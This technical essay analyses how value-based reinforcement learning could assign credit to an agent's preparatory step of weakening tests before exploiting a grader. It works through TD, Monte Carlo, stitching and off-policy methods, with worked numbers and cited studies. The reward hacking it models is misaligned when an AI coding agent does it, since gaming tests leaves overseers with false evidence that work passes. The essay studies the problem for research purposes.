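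Suppose each estimate from p1 to p9 is 0.1 below its average target. The mean squared residual is only 0.01, but the errors add up, so the estimate for p1 is too low by 0.9. Preparing then appears to be worth −0.1 + 1.0 = 0.9, the same as skipping, and its lead disappears. This would be hard to notice in the training loss, because the randomness of the final reward alone adds 7.29/9 = 0.81 to the mean squared TD error over these nine states.

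Longer returns reduce the number of estimates in this chain. Park and colleagues found that longer returns substantially improved performance on difficult simulated robot tasks, where training much larger networks was not enough. But *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that multi-step returns often gave only a modest improvement over one-step targets, and did worse on several tasks. It attributes this to stored episodes from a different policy, because a multi-step return includes the results of that policy's later actions even when they were poor.

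## How can a critic value a state from which the exploit has never been carried out?

A critic can give such a state a high value if it resembles states from which the exploit has led to reward. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the value of every state, so one rewarded episode can raise the values of many similar states. This can remove the long delay of one-step bootstrapping, but it also spreads estimation errors between similar states.

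### One feature shared by all prepared states

Suppose we replace the table in the ten-step example with a critic that has a single feature, x(s), and a single weight, w:

V̂(s) = w x(s)

The feature "prepared" is 1 in every prepared state and 0 everywhere else. Its weight starts at 0, the step size α is 0.1, and in the first episode the agent prepares and then exploits.

Under TD(0), the error at step 0 is −0.1, but the starting state has a feature of 0, so w does not change. The errors at steps 1 to 8 are zero because each state has the same estimate as the next. At step 9 the error is 10, which raises w to 1.0. The critic now values every prepared state at 1.0, so the next time the agent prepares, the TD error is −0.1 + 1.0 − 0 = 0.9. With a table, the exploit's reward doesn't affect the TD error for preparing until the tenth pass.

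A critic trained on full returns moves w a tenth of the way towards 10 at each of the nine prepared states. It ends the episode at 10 × (1 − 0.9⁹), or about 6.1. The four combinations give these estimates after one rewarded episode:

| Critic | p9 | p1 | A prepared state never visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, TD(0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table, full returns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One feature, TD(0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
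| One feature, full returns | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

If the agent now weakens the tests in a way it has never tried, both critics with the shared feature immediately assign the new state a positive value, while both tabular critics give it zero. The generalisation comes from the critic's features, whether or not the critic bootstraps.

The full-return estimate of 6.1 is larger than the TD estimate of 1.0 but no more reliable, since the true value under the starting policy is 1.9. If the next prepared episode ends in the honest task, the full-return estimate drops to 3.0, while the TD estimate stays at 1.0. The full-return critic makes nine updates towards the same final reward where the TD critic makes only one, so it effectively has a larger step size. If its α were lowered to about 0.012, it would give the same estimates as the TD critic after each episode. With α = 0.1 for both critics, both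 estimates average 1.9 in the long run, but the standard deviation is about 1.8 for the full-return estimate and 0.6 for the TD estimate.

These estimates can reinforce the preparatory actions only if the actor bootstraps from them. If the actor is trained on full returns and uses the critic only as a baseline, the preparatory actions get credit for the exploit's reward only in episodes where the agent carries out the exploit.

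This critic values unprepared states at 0 instead of 0.9, so preparing eventually leads skipping by 1.8, twice the correct lead of 0.9. Adding a second feature that equals 1 in every state would reduce the lead to 0.81.

Generalisation also requires at least one past exploit. If the agent has never exploited, every prepared episode has ended with a final reward of 1, so a critic trained only on these rewards has no basis for predicting a higher value.

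### States that only look prepared

The same feature can also be active in states where the exploit doesn't work. Suppose the agent sometimes edits a test file that the grader never runs. This edit also has a reward of −0.1, and the exploit still fails afterwards, so the edit is worth 0.8, slightly less than skipping. But the feature "prepared" is 1 after either edit, so once the first exploit has raised w to 1.0, the useless edit also gets a TD error of 0.9.

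If the agent makes the two edits equally often, w approaches 1.4, the average of 1.9 and 0.9. One-step TD then estimates the value of each edit as 1.3, while full returns still average 1.8 for the working edit and 0.8 for the useless one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found a related error in a critic trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to collect a coin. On levels unlike those in training, the critic gave high values to a proxy instead of the coin. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching a wall it had not yet passed, whereas the actor moved as far right as possible, even past the wall. An agent's behaviour may therefore not reveal what its critic values.

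*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that agents can learn a proxy goal when training rarely includes situations that distinguish it from the true goal. In the example, the honest task earns a reward of 1 after either edit, so only attempts at the exploit distinguish the two edits. Under the starting policy, the agent attempts the exploit in only a tenth of its prepared episodes.

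### How errors leak to earlier states

A smooth critic also makes errors where the true value changes sharply. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two rooms separated by a solid wall, where only one room contains a reward. Points on either side of the wall have almost the same coordinates, so the network gives them similar values, even though the agent can't cross the wall.

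A critic trained on full returns overestimated values only in a narrow strip of the empty room, right next to the wall. A TD critic made the same error, then used the inflated estimates as targets for the states that lead to the strip, and so on backwards until it overestimated much of the room. Penedones and colleagues call this *leakage propagation*.

Leakage can also hide an exploit. Suppose every prepared state has its own table entry except p5, which the critic always values at 0.9 because the edited file is out of view at that step. Under TD(0), p1 to p4 settle at 0.9 too. Preparing then appears to be worth 0.8, which is less than skipping. A critic trained on full returns is wrong only at p5.

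TD(λ) gives a result between these. Its target for p4 puts a weight of 1 − λ on the wrong estimate and λ on correct estimates of later states, so the error at p4 is 1 − λ instead of 1. The errors at p1 to p3 are the same size. At λ = 0.9, p1 is valued at 1.8 and preparing at 1.7, which is nearly the correct figure.

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, calculated how far such an error spreads in a random walk. The walk has no rewards, so all true values are zero, but the critic's estimate for the state at one end can't move from a positive value c. From every other state, the agent steps away from that end with probability p, which is below ½, and towards it with probability q = 1 − p. The TD estimate s steps from the end settles at c·rˢ, where

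r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

With p = 0.4, about 5 per cent of the error remains ten steps away at γ = 0.9, and about 64 per cent at γ = 0.99. The error hardly fades as γ approaches 1, so a discount high enough to keep a distant exploit's reward from shrinking also carries errors further.

These errors must be weighed against TD's lower variance when several routes share a state. A second example in the 2019 paper has k such routes and a final reward with variance σ². If the critic has a fixed error b in the shared state, full returns become more accurate than TD only after roughly kσ²/b² episodes. In the earlier example with 100 ways of weakening the tests, TD with an error of 0.5 stays more accurate for about 2,900 prepared episodes.

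The experiments in that paper only partly fit this pattern. The researchers trained critics on 5 to 100 episodes from small two-dimensional mazes. Full returns did better in most mazes when data were plentiful, and TD did better when data were scarce. On four Atari games, TD did well with every amount of data, while a single network trained on full returns struggled in all four. A λ of 0.75 worked well in the mazes with strong leakage but was the worst setting on Atari.

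As a remedy, Penedones and colleagues trained three networks on full returns and used them to compute a 95 per cent confidence interval for the value of each state. When a TD target fell outside the interval, they replaced it with the interval's midpoint. In most tests, this method performed nearly as well as the better of TD and full returns.

But the check could also block the generalisation that lets a critic value an exploit the agent has never used. If the agent has only ever done the honest task from a particular prepared state, the three networks may all estimate that state's value at about 1. The method would then reject a correct target of 1.9 learned from other prepared states. Penedones and colleagues warn that TD can't recover where the intervals miss the true value.

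### How deep critics generalise

The single-feature critic generalises because we gave it a suitable feature. A deep network has to learn its features, and the training targets affect how widely it shares them between states. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, study this through *interference*, the inner product of two gradients. After an update at state s with error δ, the estimate for another state s′ changes by approximately

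αδ ∇V̂(s) · ∇V̂(s′)

The inner product is 0 for two different states in a table and 1 for two prepared states in the single-feature critic. If a network starts with all estimates at zero and the inner product for p9 and p1 is ρ, the first exploit raises the estimate for p1 by 0.1 × 10 × ρ = ρ. The next TD error for preparing is then ρ − 0.1, provided the starting state's estimate hasn't changed. Fairly weak sharing (any ρ above 0.1) would therefore be enough to give preparing positive credit after a single exploit.

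Bengio and colleagues trained networks on three Atari games and measured how each update changed the prediction errors at states up to 30 steps before and after the updated one. When the targets were full returns or the estimates of an already trained network, an update also improved the predictions for neighbouring states, especially within ten steps. With Q-learning, the effect was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance, and with some optimisers it was slightly negative. In MsPacman, the gradients of neighbouring states became more alike as λ approached 1.

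They suggest that inconsistent targets are part of the reason. Suppose a critic's estimates along a path without rewards are 1, 2, 1, 2. Without discounting, the successive TD errors are 1, −1 and 1, even if the true values are all equal. If neighbouring states share weights, correcting one estimate makes the next one worse, so training may push the network to separate the states.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer another explanation. They split the error in a table of values into patterns across the states and follow how quickly each pattern shrinks. Let κ describe how smooth a pattern is, from 1 for an error that is the same in every state to −1 for one that changes sign at every step. After training time t, the remaining share of the error is

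- e^(−t) with full returns
- e^(−(1 − γκ)t) with TD

At γ = 0.99, an error common to all states shrinks 100 times more slowly with TD than with full returns, while an error that changes sign from one state to the next shrinks about twice as fast. TD therefore learns sharp local differences before broad similarities. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting these differences early makes a deep network less likely to generalise later. The formula for these rates assumes a diagonalisable transition matrix, which excludes one-way paths such as p1 to p9.

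To test this, they updated networks on one state at a time and recorded how the estimates for other states changed. Q-learning networks trained on Atari games with frequent rewards became more like tables during training, so updating one state affected other states less. In networks trained without rewards, an update to one state still changed the estimates for many others. An exploit might therefore raise the value of unfamiliar prepared states more easily in a task where other rewards are rare, though the experiments did not test exploits. Their evidence on full returns is theoretical, because they compared TD critics with networks trained by policy gradients and not with critics trained on full returns.

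Critics for language models usually start from a pretrained network, which already has many shared features. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes PPO-style training in which the critic estimates a value at every token and learns from either full returns or GAE-based targets.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) reports how well two differently trained critics carried over to new tasks. Both learned from 1,280 episodes of retail customer service. One predicted full returns as a number, and the other wrote its assessments as text and learned through a text-based form of bootstrapping. The table shows the share of the variance in returns that each one explained:

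| Critic | New retail episodes | Airline tasks, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical, full returns | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Text, bootstrapped | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Text, untrained | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Both trained critics generalised to airline tasks, and the gap between them was smaller there. But a separate model had to convert the text into probabilities of success, and only the numerical critic had been trained on the quantity being measured. The figures therefore can't isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

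A pretrained critic might also recognise from general knowledge that weakened tests allow an exploit, even before any exploit has earned a reward. It would still need to predict how often the agent will use the exploit, because the value of a state with weakened tests depends on that. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that even GPT-5 was not an accurate value model without enough knowledge of the agent it was evaluating.

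### What trained critics respond to

Researchers have inspected a few trained critics directly. *Understanding RL Vision* examined a PPO agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. Its critic estimated the discounted probability of reaching the coin, and the researchers traced those estimates to visible objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin.

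To check their analysis, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove its response to buzzsaws. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed.

Agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9 per cent of those levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones, while agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99 per cent of new ones. With 100 training levels, the critic's estimates rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised the number of steps left. A critic like this might attach the exploit's value to the time step instead of the edited test file, so the preparation would get no credit for the exploit.

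A threat against an opponent's piece in chess is a closer parallel to a prepared state, because it usually brings a gain only through a later move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested which human concepts predicted the program AlphaZero's value estimates at different points in training. The balance of pieces predicted them early on, while threats, mobility and king safety mattered only from about 32,000 training steps. The critic's estimates therefore reflected gains already on the board before they reflected opportunities. The analysis does not show whether the critic valued any particular kind of threat before the program had gained from one.

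Language models also appear to have internal estimates of success, even without a separate critic. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for one in Qwen3-8B, using 300 artificial conversations in which a model had to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as including a dash. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the words in a rewritten paragraph that satisfied the rule. The average difference gave a direction in the network along which activity rose when the model seemed to be succeeding.

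They then trained 50 copies of the model to choose one preferred word from a list. The preferred word had the highest internal value in 21 per cent of tests before training, which is close to chance, and in 36 per cent afterwards. Its value also rose in ordinary sentences, about 25 times as much as the value of control words did. Rewarding a behaviour in one setting raised its internal value in another, much as rewarding an exploit at p9 raises the value of other prepared states. But the training directly rewarded the choice of word, so the result does not show that value spreads from an exploit to the state that made it possible.

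No published study appears to have shown a trained critic valuing an exploit-enabling state before the agent had used the exploit. Researchers have begun to record when such states arise. *BenchShield* (2026) analysed 456 runs by language-model agents, 314 of which contained reward hacking. For each exploit, it identified the first observable condition that the agent later used, and it found that agents typically did legitimate work before exploiting. These records describe the agents' behaviour and don't include a critic's estimates. To show early valuation, a study would need the critic's estimates from when the enabling condition first appeared, at a stage of training before the agent had exploited it.

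## Can value learning assemble an exploit that no episode contained?

A learner that bootstraps can combine a preparatory action and an exploit into a strategy that no single episode contained, as long as its data include both parts and the parts have at least one state in common. Some episodes may include the preparatory action without the exploit, while others start from a prepared state and end in the exploit. Combining parts of different episodes in this way is called *stitching*.

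### A dataset without the complete exploit

Suppose a learner has a fixed set of episodes from the ten-step example and can't collect more:

- In 90 episodes the agent prepares and then does the honest task, for a return of 0.9.
- In 10 episodes the agent starts at p5, already prepared, and exploits, for a return of 10.
- In 100 episodes the agent skips and then does the honest task, for a return of 1.

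Episodes could start at p5 if a coding agent sometimes received a repository whose tests someone else had already weakened. No episode contains both the preparatory action and the exploit.

A learner that averages full returns in a table values each of p5 to p9 at (90 × 1 + 10 × 10)/100 = 1.9. But it values p4 at 1, because none of the exploiting episodes passed through p4. It values preparing at 0.9, which is less than its value for skipping.

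Batch TD trains the estimate for p4 towards the estimate for p5, which includes the exploiting episodes. The value of 1.9 therefore carries back to p1, and preparing is worth 1.8. Q-learning uses the value of the best action at p9, which is 10, and so values preparing at 9.9. Both methods assign a higher value to the first step of the strategy than to the alternative, even though no episode contained the whole strategy.

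| Method | p5 to p9 | p1 to p4 | Preparing | Skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full returns | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Batch TD, λ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Batch TD, λ = 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 1 |

Eligibility traces weaken the connection between the two halves. Every episode that passes through p4 ends in the honest task, with a TD error of 1 − 1.9 = −0.9 at p9, and the trace passes a fraction λ⁵ of this error back to p4. The estimates for p1 to p4 settle at 1.9 − 0.9λ⁵, so preparing has a lower estimated value than skipping when λ exceeds about 0.977.

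### Averaging and maximising

The estimates of 0.9 and 1.8 are both correct, but for different policies. Agents that prepared in the data earned 0.9. A new policy that chose actions in each state at the frequencies found in the data would earn 1.8, because it would exploit in a tenth of its visits to p9. If it prepared in 90 episodes and started at p5 in another 10, it would exploit 10 times on average, as in the data, but 9 of those exploits would follow its own preparation.

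*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to define stitching as a form of generalisation. The new policy visits the same states as the old ones overall, but can connect states that never appear in the same episode, however much data the old policies produce. Ghugare and colleagues note that SARSA, which averages over actions, and Q-learning, which takes the maximum, can both connect states this way. Only Q-learning can also evaluate policies unlike the ones that collected the data and improve on them over several steps.

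Averaging is enough to assemble the exploit in this dataset. A learner with a SARSA-style table would choose to prepare, because 1.8 is more than 1, and to exploit at p9, because 10 is more than 1. It would then get a return of 9.9, far more than its estimate of 1.8. Q-learning's maximum matters when preparing has a larger penalty or the exploit is rarer. If preparing had a reward of −2, its value would be −0.1 under averaging and 8 under Q-learning. If the data contained only one exploiting episode, averaging would give preparing a value of 0.999, just below skipping. A second such episode would raise it above skipping, whereas one is enough under Q-learning.

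### Why whole-episode returns do not connect the halves

When values are stored in a table, the full-return estimate for preparing uses only episodes in which the agent prepared, and none of them contains the exploit. More episodes of the same kinds would leave the estimate at 0.9. Reweighting the episodes to correct for a different policy wouldn't help either, because there is no episode with the complete exploit to give more weight to.

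A learner that can collect new episodes can overcome this. Its table already has a higher value for the exploit than for the honest task at p9, so its updated policy will exploit there, and the next time it prepares it will earn 9.9. But it must first prepare again despite the low estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a Monte Carlo learner that settles too early on the actions it estimates to be best may never try some of the others.

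*Return-conditioned learning* also depends on whole-episode returns. It trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and the episode's return, and the user then asks this policy for a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) that this method can fail even with unlimited data. Their example has three states. In one set of episodes, the agent starts at s0 and chooses its first action at random. If it reaches s2, it always takes the bad action there and earns nothing. In another set, the agent starts at s1, goes to s2, takes the good action and earns 1. The best strategy from s0 is to go to s2 and take the good action, but no episode contains this sequence.

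If the user asks for a return of 1 at s0, the policy has no data to follow, because every episode from s0 earned 0. If the user asks for 0, the policy goes to s2 half the time. To get the good action there, the user would have to raise the request to 1, but the usual procedure only subtracts rewards already received. The *Decision Transformer*, a return-conditioned method that also takes the history as input, fails even with the raised request, because no episode that began at s0 took the good action. In the ten-step dataset, no episode matches a request for 9.9 at the start, a request for 1 produces skipping, and a request for 0.9 produces preparation followed by the honest task.

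Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. For any return-conditioned method that looks only at the current state, there is a task with predictable transitions, and data covering every state and action, on which the method falls at least 0.5 short of the best return. The proof constructs two tasks with different rewards whose data look identical once the learner keeps only states, actions and returns, so any policy must fail on at least one of them.

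A neural network might still extrapolate to a return absent from its training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by simulating a point that moves around a wall towards a goal. Some episodes moved upwards from the start to the top of the area, and others moved from the left side towards the goal. RvS, a return-conditioned method that uses only the current state, did almost as well as the bootstrapping methods, while the Decision Transformer failed. When they added many episodes that left the start in a different direction, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier only because the most common behaviour from the start happened to lead to states from which other episodes moved towards the goal.

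Later work tries to add stitching without bootstrapping. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) trains a policy by supervised learning and also maximises the estimated probability of reaching a goal. *QHyer* (2026) estimates action values directly and trains its policy to choose actions with high values. In one simulated maze example, QHyer combined parts of routes from three regions to reach the goal. These methods still need value estimates to identify which parts are worth joining.

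### Actions that the data do not contain

In *offline* learning, which uses only stored episodes, the maximum in Q-learning can pick an overestimated action that the agent has no chance to test. Suppose the agent could also delete the tests at p9, which would earn 0, but no episode includes this action. A neural network still produces an estimate for it. If that estimate is 20, Q-learning values preparing at 19.9. An agent that could act would try the deletion and correct the mistake, but an offline learner can't. *ASTRO* (2025) names such overestimation as one of two persistent problems in offline learning. The other is the shift between the situations in the data and those the new policy meets.

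Offline methods therefore keep the learner close to its data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalises high estimates for actions outside the data. TD3+BC adds a term that makes the policy imitate the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimates for unrecorded actions by approximating a maximum over the recorded ones, giving more weight to targets above its current estimate than to targets below it. In the ten-step dataset, its estimate for preparing is 1.8 with equal weights, 2.8 with weights of 0.7 above and 0.3 below, and 5.4 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

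These restrictions still allow the stitched exploit, because the data include both preparing and exploiting in the states where the agent needs them. They make exploits that require an untried action harder to find. They can also suppress an exploit that is rare in the data, since nine out of ten recorded actions at p9 are the honest task. TD3+BC performed poorly in the point-moving test with misleading episodes, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute to some combination of instability and the method's tendency to favour common actions.

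Zhou and colleagues tested offline methods on simulated robot tasks that closely resemble the ten-step dataset. In one task, some episodes only open a drawer, and others start with the drawer open and grasp the object inside. Only the grasp earns a reward, so opening the drawer is a preparatory action. The table shows average success rates over four training runs. "Imitation" copies the recorded actions without using rewards:

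| Task | CQL | Decision Transformer | Imitation | Simulated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object, then place it in a tray | 0.22 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Open a drawer, then grasp | 0.11 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Close an upper drawer and open the lower one, then grasp | 0.34 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

CQL can stitch in principle, but it did worse than plain imitation on both drawer tasks, and its results varied widely between runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rare reward and the network's inability to represent all the intermediate value estimates may have kept it from learning accurate values. Their own method, in the last column, learns a simulator from the data, generates new episodes with it, and trains a return-conditioned policy on the best ones. In the ten-step example, a tenth of the simulated episodes that include preparation would also include the exploit. A learner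 that uses full returns could then credit preparation directly, because the simulator would already have stitched the two together.

### More data or a wider mix of data?

Ghugare and colleagues found that a popular set of maze tests was a poor measure of stitching, because most of the tested start-goal pairs already appeared together in the training data. They built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region of the maze, then asked agents to travel between regions. RvS and the Decision Transformer struggled. Ten times as much data hardly improved the Decision Transformer, and extra layers had no effect.

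Changing the training examples helped. When an episode passed near a state from another episode, the researchers sometimes replaced its goal with a state that came later in the other episode. An action recorded on the way to a junction thus also became an example of how to reach places beyond it. This improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks. The method requires a way to measure which states are close, but a simple distance between images worked surprisingly well. In another task, the agent collected one of two keys in each episode for a reward of 1, and the user asked for a return of 2, which no original episode had earned. The altered examples improved performance there as well.

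### Stitching in larger networks

These results concern policies that imitate recorded actions, but a critic trained on full returns can do better if it generalises. Suppose a critic has to give all prepared states in the ten-step dataset the same value. The honest episodes contribute 810 visits with a return of 1, and the exploiting ones contribute 50 visits with a return of 10, so the critic's estimate is about 1.52. An actor that uses this estimate for p1 would value preparing at 1.42, which is higher than the value of skipping, even though the critic never bootstrapped.

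Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested whether this happens in practice. They point out that episodes in realistic environments rarely pass through exactly the same state, so a bootstrapping learner also has to generalise between similar states. They distinguish two cases:

- In *exact stitching*, training includes routes from the start to a waypoint and from the same waypoint to the goal, but never the whole route.
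- In *generalised stitching*, the first routes end at one waypoint and the second begin at another, so the learner has to bridge the gap.

The agent moves around a grid, picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. The Quarters tasks test exact stitching on a 6×6 grid. The agent trains on moving boxes from one quarter to an adjacent quarter, and is then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do in two stages, each familiar from training. The Few-to-Many tasks test generalised stitching. Some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do during the test.

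The researchers compared several algorithms that learn to reach any requested goal. They tested TD and Monte Carlo versions of DQN and of C-learning, which estimates the probability of reaching a goal. They also tested contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), a Monte Carlo method that learns which goals tend to follow a state and action. Each agent collected 500 million steps of experience, and the researchers repeated most experiments five times.

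On Quarters with one box, the TD version of DQN succeeded almost every time in both training and testing, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the test than in training. With more boxes, only DQN kept any meaningful success on the test, and its success rate fell to 0 per cent with four boxes. The agent often failed by carrying a box straight to the final quarter while others were still in the intermediate one, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training. Stitching can therefore fail even when the agent has learned both stages, if its own behaviour leads it away from the states that connect them.

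Few-to-Many gave a different result, because the agent could complete the test without leaving familiar arrangements. CRL performed well at moving four boxes after training to move only three. In a comparison with three boxes, two of which the agent had to move in training, every method except Monte Carlo DQN did nearly as well on the test as in training. The researchers attribute Monte Carlo DQN's poor result mainly to weak exploration. TD still had a small lead overall.

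The size of the critic mattered more than this lead. The standard critic had two layers of 256 units, and the larger one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units each. The larger critic substantially raised test success for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, most of all for CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and the TD version of C-learning. An architecture that makes estimated distances obey the triangle inequality, as real travel distances do, made performance worse.

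However, the researchers varied the critic's size only on Few-to-Many. The ten-step dataset is closer to Quarters, because its two halves meet at exactly the same state, and on Quarters the Monte Carlo methods did poorly even with one box. The experiments therefore don't show whether a larger critic would let Monte Carlo methods connect a preparation to an exploit through a single shared state.

All these studies use ordinary goals such as opening drawers and moving boxes, so applying the results to exploits is an inference. The equations are the same for an exploit's reward as for any other, which supports the inference. But the box-moving agents also learned from failed episodes, because training treated states that they happened to reach as goals. A coding agent trained on a single test score doesn't get this extra training signal, and its honest episodes contain no information about what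 an exploit would earn.

### Errors that accumulate along a stitched path

A stitched strategy has no observed return, so its estimated value depends on every bootstrapped estimate between the preparation and the exploit. An accumulated error of 0.9, as in the earlier example, would erase preparation's lead of 0.8 under averaging in this dataset, but not its lead of 8.9 under Q-learning.

In the combination lock, Park and colleagues found that such errors grew with distance from the end, and that larger networks and lower learning rates did little or nothing to reduce them.

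They also tested offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion steps of data, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The data came from robots that wandered through mazes, moved random cubes or pressed random buttons, without pursuing the test goals. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at arranging eight cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger was not enough either. The benefit of larger critics in the box-moving grid, where episodes lasted 100 steps, may therefore not fully carry over to longer tasks.

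Multi-step returns shorten this chain of estimates, but they can also skip the state where two episodes meet. Suppose the preparing and exploiting episodes in the ten-step dataset shared only p5 and then followed separate paths. With three-step returns, the target for preparing uses the estimate for p3, and the target for p3 uses the estimate for p6 on the honest path, so the exploit's value never reaches preparing, which stays at 0.9. One-step returns pass through p5 and give preparing a value of 1.8.

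Park and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-step methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within each short segment of the data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) responds that such methods also assume that the learner can combine the segments, and that researchers have paid too little attention to the effects of shortening the horizon itself. SHARSA, the best method that Park and colleagues tested, learns to choose intermediate goals several steps ahead. It was the only one to make meaningful progress on all four robot tasks, but it did not master them all.

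## What happens to the credit when the data come from another policy?

A full return measures the policy that produced it. If that policy rarely exploits, its returns understate how much preparing is worth to a policy that always exploits. The standard correction multiplies rewards by ratios of action probabilities, which gives the right average but adds a lot of noise. Most practical methods therefore limit the ratios, which either slows the flow of credit to early actions or biases it.

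### Reweighting the returns

Suppose the data come from the starting policy of the ten-step example, and the learner wants to evaluate a target policy that exploits if and only if it has prepared. The observed returns after preparing average 1.8, but preparing is worth 9.9 under the target policy. The average can also be too high. If an earlier agent exploited in half of its prepared episodes, its returns after preparing average 5.4, but preparing is worth only 1.8 under the starting policy.

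The *importance ratio* of an action compares its probability under the target policy π with its probability under the behaviour policy μ:

ρₖ = π(aₖ|sₖ) / μ(aₖ|sₖ)

To evaluate an action at step t, the learner multiplies each later reward by the ratios of all the actions between them, then averages the result over episodes:

Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) = average of Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (ρₜ₊₁ ⋯ ρₖ) rₖ

In lecture notes, Csáji (2006) attributes this estimator to *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) and states that it is unbiased. It works only if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take.

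At p9 the exploit has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 and the honest task has a ratio of 0. One prepared episode in ten contributes 10 × 10 = 100 and the rest contribute 0, so the average is 10. Subtracting the 0.1 lost by preparing gives the correct value of 9.9. But the standard deviation rises from 2.7 to 30, so it takes 100 prepared episodes to reduce the standard error to 3, which is about a third of the advantage of preparing under the target policy.

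Actions that don't affect the reward make this far worse. Suppose that at each of steps 1 to 8 the behaviour policy chooses between two such actions with equal probability, and the target policy always takes the first. The ratio at each of these steps is then 2 or 0. Only one prepared episode in 2,560 has a nonzero weight, and the ratios scale its reward of 10 up to 25,600. The standard deviation is about 506, and reaching the same precision takes about 28,000 prepared episodes.

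### A general update with adjustable traces

A critic lets the learner limit the ratios without losing the right answer. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, wrote many off-policy methods as one update:

Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) ← Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) + α Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ (cₜ₊₁ ⋯ cₖ) δₖ

δₖ = rₖ + γ Σₐ π(a|sₖ₊₁) Q̂(sₖ₊₁,a) − Q̂(sₖ,aₖ)

The TD error δₖ uses the target policy's average value in the next state. The product of the *trace coefficients* c from step t+1 to step k determines how much of δₖ reaches the action at step t. When k = t, the product is empty and equals 1, so an action always learns from its own TD error. A coefficient below the importance ratio ρ partly cuts the trace, and a coefficient of 0 cuts it completely.

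The methods differ in their choice of c:

- *Importance sampling* uses the full ratio, ρ.
- *Watkins's Q(λ)* has a greedy target policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. It uses λ for greedy actions and 0 for all others.
- *Tree Backup*, from the paper by Precup, Sutton and Singh, uses λπ(a|s).
- *Retrace*, which Munos and colleagues proposed, uses λ min(1, ρ).
- *Peng's Q(λ)* uses λ for every action and never cuts the trace. Its TD error values the next state under a mixture of the two policies, with weight λ on the behaviour policy.

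Munos and colleagues proved that, for tabular values and γ below 1, the expected update converges to the target policy's values whenever every c lies between 0 and ρ. Tree Backup, Retrace and Watkins's rule all satisfy this condition, so cutting their traces slows learning but does not change the values they converge to. Peng's Q(λ) violates the condition whenever ρ is below λ.

With a greedy target policy, Tree Backup and Retrace both reduce to Watkins's rule. They differ when the target policy is random. The table shows the fraction of the exploit's TD error that reaches preparing at λ = 1. Both policies choose between two equally likely actions at each of steps 1 to 8, and the behaviour policy exploits with probability 0.1:

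| Method | Target exploits with probability 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Tree Backup | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| Retrace | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Peng's Q(λ) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tree Backup cuts almost all of the trace even in the first column, where the two policies are identical. Retrace keeps the whole trace there, and it never multiplies a TD error by more than 1.

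Munos and colleagues tested these methods on 60 Atari games, using short sequences of stored experience. Retrace and Tree Backup did far better than one-step Q-learning early in training and kept their lead. Retrace had the best score in 30 games and Tree Backup in 15. Because the sequences were short, credit across longer gaps still depended on bootstrapping.

### When exploration cuts the trace

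Suppose the agent usually skips, so preparing is an exploratory action. The exploration reduces the credit of earlier actions but not of preparing itself, because the product of coefficients starts with the next action. For example, if a coding agent has to find the test file before editing it, and the edit is exploratory, Watkins's rule carries the exploit's reward back to the edit but no further. The search gets no credit until the edit's estimated value is the highest in its state.

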